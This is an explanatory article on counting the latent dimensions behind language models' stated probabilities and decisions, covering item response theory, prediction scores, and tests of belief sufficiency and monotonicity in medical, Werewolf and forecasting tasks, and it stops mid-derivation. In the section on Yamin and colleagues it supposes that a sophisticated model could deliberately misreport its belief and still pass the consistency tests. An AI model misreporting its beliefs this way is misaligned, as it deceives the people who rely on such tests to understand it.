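# How many latent dimensions underlie the choice behaviour of language models

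## What it means to count the dimensions behind a model's choices

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a lot of text to answer questions in text. Its answers to different questions about the same situation are usually somewhat consistent. For example, a model that puts a high probability on an event will more often than not accept a bet on it. Researchers study how far this consistency goes by fitting statistical models in which all the answers depend on a few hidden, or latent, quantities. The number of quantities they need is the number of latent dimensions. This number bears on whether it makes sense to speak of a model's beliefs or preferences, because both words imply that something compact underlies many separate responses.

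Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models about patients from an American health survey. One patient was a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 who reported no hypertension, diabetes or cardiovascular disease. In separate prompts, a model had to give the probability that he has chronic kidney disease, as a number between 0 and 1, decide whether to screen him for it, and decide whether to accept a bet that gains nine points if he has the disease and loses one point if he does not. Could a single number predict all three answers?

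### One number and three answers

The man is a *case*, one situation put to the model, and the response to each prompt about him is an *output*. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that an analyst infers from some responses to predict others. We call it $z$ and let it run from 0 to 1. Each independent number in the latent state is one *latent dimension*. If $z$ accounts for everything that the three answers have in common, one dimension is enough. If the screening decision and the bet both also depended on something else, such as how alarming the man's profile sounds apart from his chance of disease, each patient would need two numbers. An influence on the screening decision alone would look like noise, because knowing it would not help predict any other answer.

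The *response function* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output at each value of $z$. Probabilities come in because the same prompt can draw different answers. Smolin and Wilder ran their models at temperature 1, a setting at which the program samples its words at random from the probabilities it has computed. For yes-or-no outputs they used a logistic curve:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0.$$

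The log odds of a yes increase linearly with the log odds of $z$, and each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The probability of a yes is one half at the *decision threshold*, the value of $z$ whose log odds equal $-\alpha/\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. The stated probabilities scatter around an average of $z$, which links the hidden scale to ordinary probabilities.

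As an invented example, let $\beta$ be 2 for both decisions, with $\alpha=4.39$ for screening (a threshold of 10%) and $\alpha=2.77$ for the bet (a threshold of 20%). When $z=0.30$, its log odds are −0.85, so the log odds of screening are $4.39-1.69=2.70$, a probability of 94%.

| Latent value $z$ | Average stated probability | Chance of "screen" | Chance of "accept the bet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 18% | 4% |
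| 0.10 | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 94% | 75% |

A bet that gains nine or loses one breaks even at 10%, so a model with these curves turns down some bets that would gain on average. This is consistent with the one-number account, because the two decisions can have different thresholds and still depend on the same $z$.

Both decision columns only rise as $z$ rises. Such a response function is *monotone*, meaning that a higher latent value never makes the response less likely. This requirement excludes a family of models that Sijtsma and Junker (2006) describe in *Item Response Theory*, in which a response is most likely near some ideal point and less likely on either side, as when a drinker prefers moderately bitter beer. A physician might behave this way too, leaving low-risk patients alone, screening those at moderate risk and treating obvious cases without a screening test.

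The remaining assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once $z$ is known, one output gives no further information about another. Answers can still be related across patients. If half the patients in a group have $z=0.05$ and half have $z=0.30$, the model accepts the bet 39% of the time over the whole group but 63% of the time among the patients it screens, because the screening decision is evidence about which half a patient belongs to. Within either half, it gives no further information, and the chance of both answers is the product of the two chances in the table. Sijtsma and Junker point out that the assumption often fails for people, who learn from a test as they take it. Similarly, if a language model answered all the questions in one conversation, an earlier answer could influence a later one. Each of Smolin and Wilder's prompts includes the full patient profile, so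 the model can answer it without seeing its other answers.

Psychologists developed most of these methods to measure people. Sijtsma and Junker trace them to Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement and Lord's 1952 work, which related the chance of answering a test question correctly to a hidden ability. Here, the language model replaces the person taking the test, and prompts replace the test questions. The same assumptions also work well outside testing. In *Dealing with non-ignorable nonresponse in survey sampling*, Matei and Ranalli (2018) infer a single latent "will to respond" from the survey questions that people leave blank, and they call the assumption of one dimension possibly the strongest of the three assumptions.

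### How to score a prediction

A statistical model with more dimensions can always fit the answers in hand at least as well as the simpler model it contains, so judging by fit alone favours complexity. *Held-out prediction* removes that advantage by testing the model on responses that were not used to fit it or to infer the latent value. The analyst estimates the curves on some patients, infers $z$ for a new patient from some of his answers, and predicts another of his answers before looking at it.

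Suppose $z$ is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.30, equally often, and the curves are those in the table. Before seeing any answer, the analyst puts the chance of accepting the bet at 32%, the average of the last column. Then the model recommends screening. By Bayes' rule, the three values of $z$ now have probabilities of 11%, 31% and 58%, and the predicted chance of accepting the bet rises to 49%. If the model had recommended against screening, the predicted chance would have fallen to 12%. A second latent dimension is worth adding only if it brings forecasts like these closer to the model's actual answers.

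One measure of closeness is the *concordance index*, the share of case pairs that the predictions rank in the right order. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* explains that for yes-or-no outputs, only pairs with one yes and one no are usable. Suppose the model screens patients A and B and declines to screen C and D, and the predicted chances of screening were 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. The predictions rank three of the four usable pairs correctly and wrongly put B below C, so the index is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If the predictions for B and C had been equal, that pair would have counted as half under the rule Smolin and Wilder follow. According to *The C-index Multiverse* (2025), the choice of rule can matter a good deal when many predictions tie. For yes-or-no outcomes, the index is the same as the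 area under the ROC curve, the name many papers use, as *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* notes.

Concordance looks only at order. *Out-of-sample $R^2$* looks at the size of the errors and compares them with those of a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always states the average:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors of the average}}.$$

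If a screening is coded as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average for the same four patients is 0.5, and its squared errors add up to 1. The squared errors of the predictions are 0.01, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01, or 0.74 in all, so $R^2$ is 0.26. Halving every prediction keeps the order the same, so concordance stays at 0.75, but the squared errors grow to 1.035 and $R^2$ drops to about −0.04. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, stress that $R^2$ on new data has no lower limit, whereas the textbook $R^2$ of a fitted regression runs from 0 to 1. A negative value means that the plain average did better than the predictions. Their baseline is the average of the data used for fitting. Smolin and Wilder use the average of the test answers themselves, which is slightly harder to beat because it is the constant with the smallest squared error on those answers.

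A one-dimensional account can be exactly right even if neither score reaches 1. In the earlier group, where half the patients have $z=0.05$ and half have $z=0.30$, even an analyst who knew the true $z$ and the true curves could reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.58 and a concordance of about 0.88, because the screening decisions are partly random. We can therefore infer little about the number of dimensions from a middling score without comparing it with a richer model's score on the same answers.

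### Three things one can count

The kidney example counts *numbers per case*, meaning how many numbers the analyst must attach to each patient to account for a single language model's answers about him. Sijtsma and Junker define the dimension as the smallest number of latent traits that explains the relations among the responses, possibly subject to further restrictions such as monotonicity. In principle, the analyst can find it by adding latent variables until they account for all the association among the outputs.

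A different literature counts *orderings*. It studies choices between items, such as which of two jokes is funnier. The simplest model gives every item a score, adds random noise to each score and picks the item with the higher total. Economists call this a random utility model. It shares an ancestor with the test models, since McFadden, who made such models standard in economics in the 1970s, wrote in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The scores put the items in one order from best to worst. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask whether one such order is enough for a given language model or whether its choices come from a mixture of several. A second ordering adds a new score for each item and a weight for how often that ordering governs the choice. *Do large language models rank moral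 values?* (2026) tests whether a single order is adequate for seven moral principles. The order counts as adequate if, for every pair, the probability that the model judges a violation of the higher-ranked principle to be worse meets a fixed threshold, which is never set below one half.

One can also count *factors across models*. The rows of the data are then whole language models, the columns are benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and a factor is a latent variable along which the models differ. The terms are easy to confuse because the mathematics is closely related. A 2021 survey, also called *Item Response Theory*, treats the test models as factor models for categorical data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance. *A Rosetta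 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes one capability number per model, though it also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, which separates models strong in coding and weak in vision and mathematics from the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts a two-factor solution by Ilić and Gignac, with one general factor and another for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

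Other studies have found three factors and eight. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, attributes the difference as much to the rule for when to stop adding factors as to the data. In Zhu's data, which covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard, the standard stopping rules kept one factor, but three factors predicted held-out scores on benchmarks of paid professional work better than one did. Using three factors reduced mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037, roughly 0.04 on the $R^2$ scale. However, three factors predicted worse than one when Zhu replaced the linear prediction methods with decision-tree methods.

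A count of one in any of these senses doesn't imply a count of one in the others. Suppose a group of models each answer every kidney question from one number per patient, but their screening and betting thresholds vary independently from model to model. Each model needs only one number per case, but describing how the models differ takes two factors. Now suppose the models all respond both to the chance of disease and to how alarming the profile sounds, and differ only in a general readiness to say yes. Then there are two numbers per case and one factor across models. Whether a model's choices follow a single ordering is also a separate question, since a model with a one-dimensional view of kidney patients might still choose between jokes by one standard on some occasions and another on others.

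### Reading a latent variable as a belief or as a preference

Calling $z$ a belief adds to the statistics the claim that $z$ concerns a particular fact, here whether the man has kidney disease, that it rises as the model leans towards the fact being true, and that every answer about the fact depends on it. The model's goals then affect its answers through the thresholds. For example, we would expect a screening threshold of 10% from a decision-maker for whom missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. So even the one-dimensional account includes preferences, as part of the response functions. These functions are the same for every patient, while the belief changes from patient to patient.

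Reading a latent score as a preference means claiming that it measures how strongly the model favours an option over the alternatives, and that choices between pairs follow from the scores. No outside fact can make a joke's score wrong in the way that facts about a patient can make a belief about that patient wrong. The reading depends on the question as well as the formula. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two cities has the larger population, and scores fitted to those choices look more like beliefs about size. They use "preferences" only in an *as if* sense, for behaviour that can be explained as though orderings had produced it, and make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

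The noise can also be interpreted in two ways. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts the psychological tradition, which treats choice itself as random, with McFadden's approach, which treats each person's choice as determined and uses the random term to represent what the analyst cannot observe. Both interpretations probably apply to a language model at temperature 1. Its sampling is random, and anything in the patient's profile that the curves leave out adds to the noise.

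Predicting choices accurately does not show which reading is right, or whether either is. Wilder argues in a blog post on the psychology of language models that a system can be perfectly predictable yet have no beliefs, and that any behaviour will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. On this view, the word "belief" means something only if we limit in advance how a belief can show up in action. Requiring monotone curves and a single number per case sets limits of this kind.

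## Theory: what a single latent variable rules out

The claim that one number per case lies behind a model's answers excludes nothing unless the response functions are restricted, because with sufficiently flexible functions a single real number could encode any behaviour. Suppose a model screens a certain patient with probability 0.37 and accepts a bet that he has the disease with probability 0.19. Alternating the digits of the two rates gives 0.3179. A response function that reads every other digit, starting with the 3, returns 0.37, and one that reads the remaining digits returns 0.19. The same method works for any two rates, to any number of decimal places, and for sixteen rates as well as two. Smolin and Wilder restrict their response functions for this reason.

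Functions that extract digits in this way are very irregular. When $z$ goes from 0.3179 to 0.3180, the chance of accepting the bet drops from 0.19 to 0.10. When it goes from 0.3099 to 0.3100, the chance of screening drops from 0.39 to 0.30. It would be odd to call $z$ a degree of belief if a tiny increase in it could make the model much less likely to act on the belief.

Conditional independence alone doesn't help us rule out a single latent variable. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved that a set of two-valued variables has a common cause, meaning a latent variable that makes them conditionally independent, exactly when the variables have a joint distribution. A joint distribution is a consistent set of probabilities for all the combinations of values. If there is a common cause, averaging over its values gives the joint distribution. To prove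 the converse, they construct a cause. A set of $n$ yes-or-no answers has $2^n$ possible patterns, so we can number the patterns and let the latent variable be the number of the one that occurs. Once we know this number, every answer is certain, so learning one gives no further information about another. For the thirteen yes-or-no decisions that Smolin and Wilder collected on each case, a latent variable with 8,192 values is enough.

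This variable only relabels the data, and Suppes and Zanotti say that its artificial character severely limits its scientific interest. Their theorem does exclude some correlations in physics. Three variables that each take the values 1 and −1 equally often cannot all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another, because if $X$ is always the opposite of $Y$ and $Y$ is always the opposite of $Z$, then $X$ equals $Z$. Quantum experiments can produce correlations that no joint distribution allows, since physicists cannot make all the measurements on the same particle. But if a table contains a language model's answer to every prompt for every case, the frequencies of the answer patterns already form a joint distribution. Any testable content must therefore come from restrictions on the response functions.

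### What monotone curves forbid

Suppose we put each of two prompts to a model many times for patients A and B, and it says yes at these rates:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Patient B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If both response functions increase with $z$, A must have the higher latent value to fit prompt 1, and B must have it to fit prompt 2. No single number per patient can satisfy both conditions. More flexible curves cannot remove this contradiction as long as they stay monotone, because the argument depends only on their direction. A second latent dimension removes it because prompt 1 can then depend mostly on one number and prompt 2 mostly on another, with A high on the first and low on the second.

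The psychologist Donald Bamber turned this reasoning into a general method, state-trace analysis, in 1979. The analyst plots one response measure against another, with a point for each case or experimental condition. If one latent variable drives both measures through monotone functions, the points lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. A and B alone could lie on a falling curve, as they would if a yes to prompt 2 meant the opposite of a yes to prompt 1. A patient C with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 would rule out a falling curve too. Both rates rise from A to C, but from B to A one rises and the other falls, so no monotone curve passes through all three points.

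More flexible curves fix a different kind of misfit. Suppose patients D, E and F have rates of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 on prompt 1 and 0.10, 0.12 and 0.90 on prompt 2. Both prompts rank the patients in the same order, so one number per patient is enough. But the simple logistic curves of Smolin and Wilder make the log odds on one prompt a linear function of the log odds on the other. If they fit D and F exactly, they predict 0.50 for E on prompt 2, where the true rate is 0.12. A monotone curve that stays almost flat and then rises steeply fits all three.

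The two extensions therefore test for different failures, but a second dimension can also absorb some of the misfit at E by giving that patient an unusual second number. If adding a dimension improves predictions, the analyst should check whether flexible curves bring the same improvement before concluding that there are two quantities. This check is unnecessary if a reversal like the one between A and B is real. With 20 samples per prompt and patient, the gap of 0.4 on prompt 1 is about 2.8 standard errors, and the gap of 0.3 on prompt 2 is only about 2. In a study with hundreds of patients, some pairs would show a reversal of this size by chance.

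### Testing with one answer per prompt

Smolin and Wilder sampled only one answer to each prompt for each patient, so their data don't give yes-rates for individual patients. Reversals still affect the covariance between the two answers across patients. If half the patients are like A and half are like B, the average yes-rates for the two prompts are 0.6 and 0.45, and the model says yes to both prompts for 24% of patients. If the answers were unrelated, it would do so for 27%, so the covariance is −0.03.

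A one-dimensional model with increasing curves never produces a negative covariance between the answers to two prompts. If two patients are drawn at random, the one with the higher $z$ has at least as high a yes-rate on both prompts, so the product of the two differences in rate is zero or positive. Averaged over all pairs of patients, this product is twice the covariance between the rates. Because of conditional independence, the covariance between the rates equals the covariance between the answers.

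The same holds within any subgroup that we pick out by the patients' other answers. Rosenbaum, in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory*, derived this for test questions in 1984, and Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, extended it to responses with more than two values. They call the property conditional association. Split the outputs into two sets, $Y$ and $Z$. Then

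$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(\varphi(Y),\,\psi(Y)\mid h(Z)\big)\ge 0$$

for all increasing functions $\varphi$ and $\psi$ and for any function $h$, increasing or not. Here $\varphi$ and $\psi$ might be two single answers or two total scores, and $h$ defines the subgroups.

Looking at subgroups matters because several popular checks cannot tell one dimension from several, as Ellis and Sijtsma (2023) show in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*. One check is whether all correlations between questions are zero or positive, and another is whether the chance of a yes to each question rises with the total score on the others. Suppose five questions measure one trait and five others measure an independent trait. This test has two dimensions but passes both checks, because no correlation is negative and a yes to each question becomes more likely as the total score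 on the others rises.

Conditioning on the total score can expose the second trait. Suppose each trait is independently high or low, equally often, and a patient answers yes with probability 0.9 to questions about a high trait and 0.1 to questions about a low one. Over all patients, two questions about different traits have zero covariance. But patients with middling totals mostly have one high trait and one low one, and among patients with exactly one high trait the covariance is $0.09-0.25=-0.16$. These patients show the same reversal as A and B, which is hidden in the full population by patients whose traits are both high or both low.

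Ellis and Sijtsma build a test on this idea, using a weighted total of the other answers. In their simulations it rarely raised false alarms. In large samples, it detected extra dimensions more often than a test based on the plain total when one dimension mattered more than the other or when there was a third. The plain total did better in small samples with two equally important dimensions. A complete test of conditional association is impossible in practice because most answer patterns never occur, even in samples of 10,000 people. The same problem would arise for a language model with 8,192 possible decision patterns and a few hundred cases.

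Passing every such test would not quite prove that there is one dimension. Ellis and Junker found necessary and sufficient conditions, but these apply to an infinite sequence of questions. The conditions require conditional association, and they also require the remaining dependence between answers to vanish as we condition on more and more of the other answers. We can only look for violations because we have just sixteen prompts.

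### The linear case

Charles Spearman's tetrad condition is stricter, because it assumes that every output is a linear function of one factor plus independent noise. Suppes and Zanotti give the formula behind it. The correlation between two variables that remains when we hold a common cause fixed is zero exactly when their ordinary correlation equals the product of their correlations with the cause. If outputs 1 to 4 have correlations $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_4$ with the factor, then $\rho_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$ for every pair, and so

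$$\rho_{12}\,\rho_{34}=\rho_{13}\,\rho_{24}=\rho_{14}\,\rho_{23}.$$

Each product equals $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Two outputs are too few for a test, because some common cause can account for any correlation between them. With four outputs, a single latent variable must explain six correlations using only four factor correlations, which leaves two equations to check.

For example, if the four outputs correlate with a single factor at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all three products are about 0.30. If outputs 1 and 2 instead depend on one factor and outputs 3 and 4 on another, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the first product is still 0.30 but the other two fall to about 0.08. All six correlations between outputs are positive in both cases, so checking only their signs would miss the second factor.

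Curved response functions also break the equations. For example, four decisions with no noise might each be a yes whenever $z$ exceeds its own threshold, with overall yes-rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Then $z$ alone determines every decision, yet $\rho_{12}\rho_{34}$ is 0.375 and the other two products are 0.167. Decisions with nearby thresholds are more strongly correlated than a linear factor allows. Smolin and Wilder deliberately varied the thresholds in their prompts, so a linear factor analysis of those decisions could report a second factor that reflects only the spacing of the thresholds.

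### Why a belief should move choices in one direction

All of these tests except Spearman's assume monotone curves, but a one-dimensional model doesn't need them. In *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026), several hidden reasons can lead to the same answer, and the chance of a correct answer can fall over part of the ability scale. The curve can have a peak only if there are at least two reasons for answering wrongly, and a dip only if there are at least two for answering correctly. Lee and Jo require monotonicity for the test as a whole, not for each question. If only the total number of yeses must rise with the latent variable, A and B no longer need two dimensions. A's rates add up to 1.1 and B's to 1.0, so A gets the higher value, and the curve for prompt 2 slopes downwards between them. Reversals are therefore evidence of a second dimension only if we have a reason to expect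 each curve to be monotone.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, get one from decision theory. Let $\theta$ be the unknown state, such as whether a patient is ill, and let $b$ be an agent's belief, a probability for each possible state. If action $a$ has utility $u(a,\theta)$, its expected utility is $v_a(b)=\sum_\theta b_\theta\,u(a,\theta)$. A strictly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Yamin and colleagues allow for much looser behaviour. Their agent, a *perturbed utility maximiser*, chooses a probability for each action by solving

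$$q(b)=\arg\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\sum_a \lambda_a v_a(b)-C(\lambda)\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over all ways of dividing probability among the actions. The penalty $C$ is a strictly convex function, and in typical cases it discourages the agent from putting all the probability on one action.

The earlier bet gains nine points or loses one. If the probability of illness is $p$, accepting is worth $10p-1$ points on average, and declining is worth nothing. If one point is one unit of utility and $C$ is the negative entropy of the choice probabilities, the log odds of accepting equal $10p-1$. The agent then accepts 38% of the time when $p=0.05$, half the time when $p=0.10$ and 88% of the time when $p=0.30$. Other choices of the penalty $C$ reproduce every random utility model. They also reproduce an agent that trades off expected utility against departures from a default policy, and many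 methods for training language models build in this trade-off.

In this framework, utilities depend only on the action and the state. If they could also depend on other details of the case, we could explain any behaviour without mentioning beliefs, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the model did for each patient and 0 to everything else. The digit trick does the same thing with response functions.

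Two testable consequences follow. One is that the belief must be a *sufficient statistic*: once we know it, the action adds no information about the true state. This is because the details of the case affect the agent's choice probabilities only through the belief. Fixing the belief therefore fixes those probabilities, and the action is just a random draw from them. Yamin and colleagues show that this also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as people do in prospect theory. Suppose a model states a 20% probability of illness for each patient in a large group. If 30% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, against 10% of the others, its actions contain information that the stated 20% left out. This condition relates actions to the true state, unlike the conditional independence in Smolin and Wilder's model, which relates outputs to each other.

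The other consequence is monotonicity. Let $q$ and $q'$ be the agent's choice probabilities at beliefs $b$ and $b'$, with expected utilities $v$ and $v'$. Since $q$ is the best choice at $b$ and $q'$ is the best at $b'$,

$$q\cdot v-C(q)\ge q'\cdot v-C(q'),\qquad q'\cdot v'-C(q')\ge q\cdot v'-C(q).$$

When we add the two inequalities, the penalties cancel and leave $(q'-q)\cdot(v'-v)\ge 0$. The same cancellation works around any closed loop of beliefs, and the resulting family of inequalities is known as *cyclic monotonicity*. If there are only two states, expected utility is a straight-line function of the probability $p$ that $\theta=1$, so $v'-v=(p'-p)\,d$, where $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$ is the extra value of action $a$ when the patient is ill. Cyclic monotonicity then reduces to the requirement that

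$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

never falls as $p$ rises. With two actions, this means that the chance of the action that is relatively better for ill patients never falls, which is the monotone curve we needed. Any such curve is compatible with some penalty $C$, so the theory supports Smolin and Wilder's flexible curves as much as their simple logistic ones.

With three actions, the rate of each one need not rise or fall steadily, even if a single latent variable drives the choice. Suppose a model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, and it defers most often at moderate probabilities and rarely at low or high ones. The theory allows this because it constrains only the weighted sum. If $d$ is 0 for ruling the illness out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it, the sum can rise steadily while the rate of deferral rises and then falls. So the physician who screens only patients at moderate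 risk can still be acting on a single belief.

Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse. If the stated beliefs pass both tests, and $C$ need only be convex rather than strictly convex, then some perturbed utility maximiser holds those beliefs and produces the same joint distribution of beliefs, actions and outcomes. The proof uses a theorem of Rockafellar's to build the penalty from the cyclic inequalities. No further test on the same data could then distinguish the model from this agent. This does not show that the model reports truthfully, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could deliberately misreport its belief and still pass. Yamin and colleagues also note that an agent that acts at random and states random probabilities satisfies the sufficiency condition. That agent would also pass weak monotonicity, because its choice rate is constant and so never falls. It is therefore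 worth checking that choices change with the stated belief.

### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes data came from real patient records and a health survey, while the fever and colic data came from probability models built by an expert. The language models were GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. Each model was given 200 patient descriptions per condition, five times each. It stated a probability and, in a separate context, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

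Stated beliefs failed the sufficiency test in all sixteen combinations of model and setting. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained one predictor of the true condition on the stated probability alone and another on the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error on held-out data, averaged over the four settings. The last two columns compare the ordinary spread of repeated answers with the typical difference between answers when the model was told that squared error would determine the score.

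| Model | Error reduction from adding the action (95% interval) | Spread of repeated probabilities | Difference under the scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. The averages support this better than the heart disease results do, where the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help, as expected, since a monotone recalibration can relabel or merge the stated values but cannot add information that they lack.

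The models did better on monotonicity. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five bins and searched for utility weights that would make the weighted sum rise from each bin to the next. The rise was reliably positive in nine of the sixteen combinations, and in six the data were compatible with a sum that was flat in places. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever showed a small but reliable violation. In most combinations, the models' choices changed in the expected direction with their stated beliefs, even though those beliefs were incomplete.

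The models did less well at keeping their probabilities consistent. By the rules of probability, a model's estimate for a patient should equal the average of the estimates it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely it thinks each possibility is. The models typically made much larger errors on this check than a statistical baseline did, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. So a model's choices can consistently follow a latent number even when its stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

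A failure of sufficiency does not by itself show that there is a second dimension, because noise in the stated probabilities can also cause it. Suppose that a model's choices depend on one latent value, which is 0.10 for some patients and 0.30 for others, and that the model states 20% for some patients in each group. If the latent value tracks the truth, the patients at 0.30 are more often ill, and the model also diagnoses them more often. Among the patients given 20%, the diagnosis then helps predict who is ill, even though the model's choices depend on only one latent value. Repeated answers from these models typically varied by about ten percentage points, so such noise was certainly present. Inferring the latent value from many answers reduces the problem, and when Smolin and Wilder did this, the remaining dependence was usually small for capable models.

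### How many numbers a belief takes

A belief about a question with two possible answers is one number, because the two probabilities add up to 1. For example, the probability that a patient is ill determines the probability that he is not. With three possible answers, two of the probabilities are free and the third follows from them. In general, a belief about a question with $K$ possible answers takes $K-1$ numbers.

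Suppose a model distinguishes between no kidney disease, early disease and advanced disease. It gives one patient a 60% chance of early disease and a 10% chance of advanced disease, and gives another patient 20% and 30%. A bet on early disease then looks better for the first patient, and a bet on advanced disease looks better for the second. This is the same reversal as in the example of A and B, but here the beliefs behind it are coherent. An analyst who assumed a single dimension would wrongly conclude that they were not. If every prompt asked only whether the patient had any kidney disease, the probabilities would be 70% and 50%, and one number would again be enough, because choices depend only on the parts of a belief that affect the payoffs.

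Since Smolin and Wilder asked only two-state questions, the belief account predicts a single dimension in all of their data. A second dimension would count against that account as they state it, though not necessarily against the model having beliefs. For example, a model might place less value on screening very old patients, whatever their chance of disease. The second dimension would then measure the value the model places on screening, which affects the screening decisions but not the bets.

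## One inferred belief as a predictor of sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder tested the one-dimensional account in three domains, with 500 cases in each. The first is the kidney screening already described, which uses patients from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. The second is Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly have the role of werewolf and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The transcripts are of games between language models and come from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The model under test reads everything that one non-werewolf player could observe up to some turn, and the unknown is whether another player is a werewolf. In one case, the observer is Alex and the other player is Jamie. The game began with eight players, two of them werewolves. The werewolves have killed one villager, and only one player has spoken.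 Alex has six suspects, so Jamie's chance of being a werewolf is one third before taking the discussion into account.

The third domain is forecasting social-science survey experiments. In one case, some participants read an article about a rising stock market and others read one about Verizon's place in a ranking of phone networks. Everyone then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year, from 1 to 5. The unknown is whether the stock-market group's average rating is higher than the Verizon group's. The true answer was yes in about 18% of the kidney disease test cases, 48% of the Werewolf cases and 40% of the forecasting cases.

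### Nine models and the cases they kept

The nine models were DeepSeek V3.2, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They do not include the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as a fast and affordable one, both below the flagship, Sol. Smolin and Wilder did not test Sol, any Claude or Gemini model, or GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). They also did not test two later flagships, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe. "Highly capable" therefore means capable relative to these nine, which Smolin and Wilder rank by an index from the company Artificial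 Analysis.

They kept a case only if a program could read the model's answers to all sixteen prompts about it. The table shows how many of the 500 cases in each domain they dropped for each model, starting with the model that had the most dropped.

| Model | Werewolf cases lost | Survey experiments lost | Kidney patients lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 185 | 101 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93 | 0 | 0 |
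| GLM-5 | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. If just 2.8% of answers were unreadable, independently of one another, that would be enough to cause this. But if the failures were concentrated in long or confusing games, the remaining cases are easier than average, and Llama's Werewolf score is probably too high. The filter also left only 315 cases, about 63 of them for testing. It removed almost none of the two GPT-5.6 models' cases, so it may distort the comparison between weak and strong models, but it can hardly explain the strong models' results.

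### The sixteen prompts

Three of the sixteen outputs are estimates of how likely the unknown is. The first is a probability between 0 and 1, the second is a rating on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the third is a choice among five probability ranges, which for kidney disease run from "less than 5.07%" to "29.72% or higher".

The other thirteen outputs are yes-or-no decisions. One has no stated threshold or payoff. Depending on the scenario, the decision is whether to screen the patient, whether to vote Jamie out if this were the final vote of the game, or which of the two experimental conditions to carry forward into a new experiment. The remaining twelve are four decision problems, each framed in three ways. One example is the problem with a threshold of 33.3%, where $p$ is the probability of kidney disease.

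In the first framing, the prompt says to screen if $p$ is at least 33.3%. In the second, it offers a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he does not. The average gain is

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1,$$

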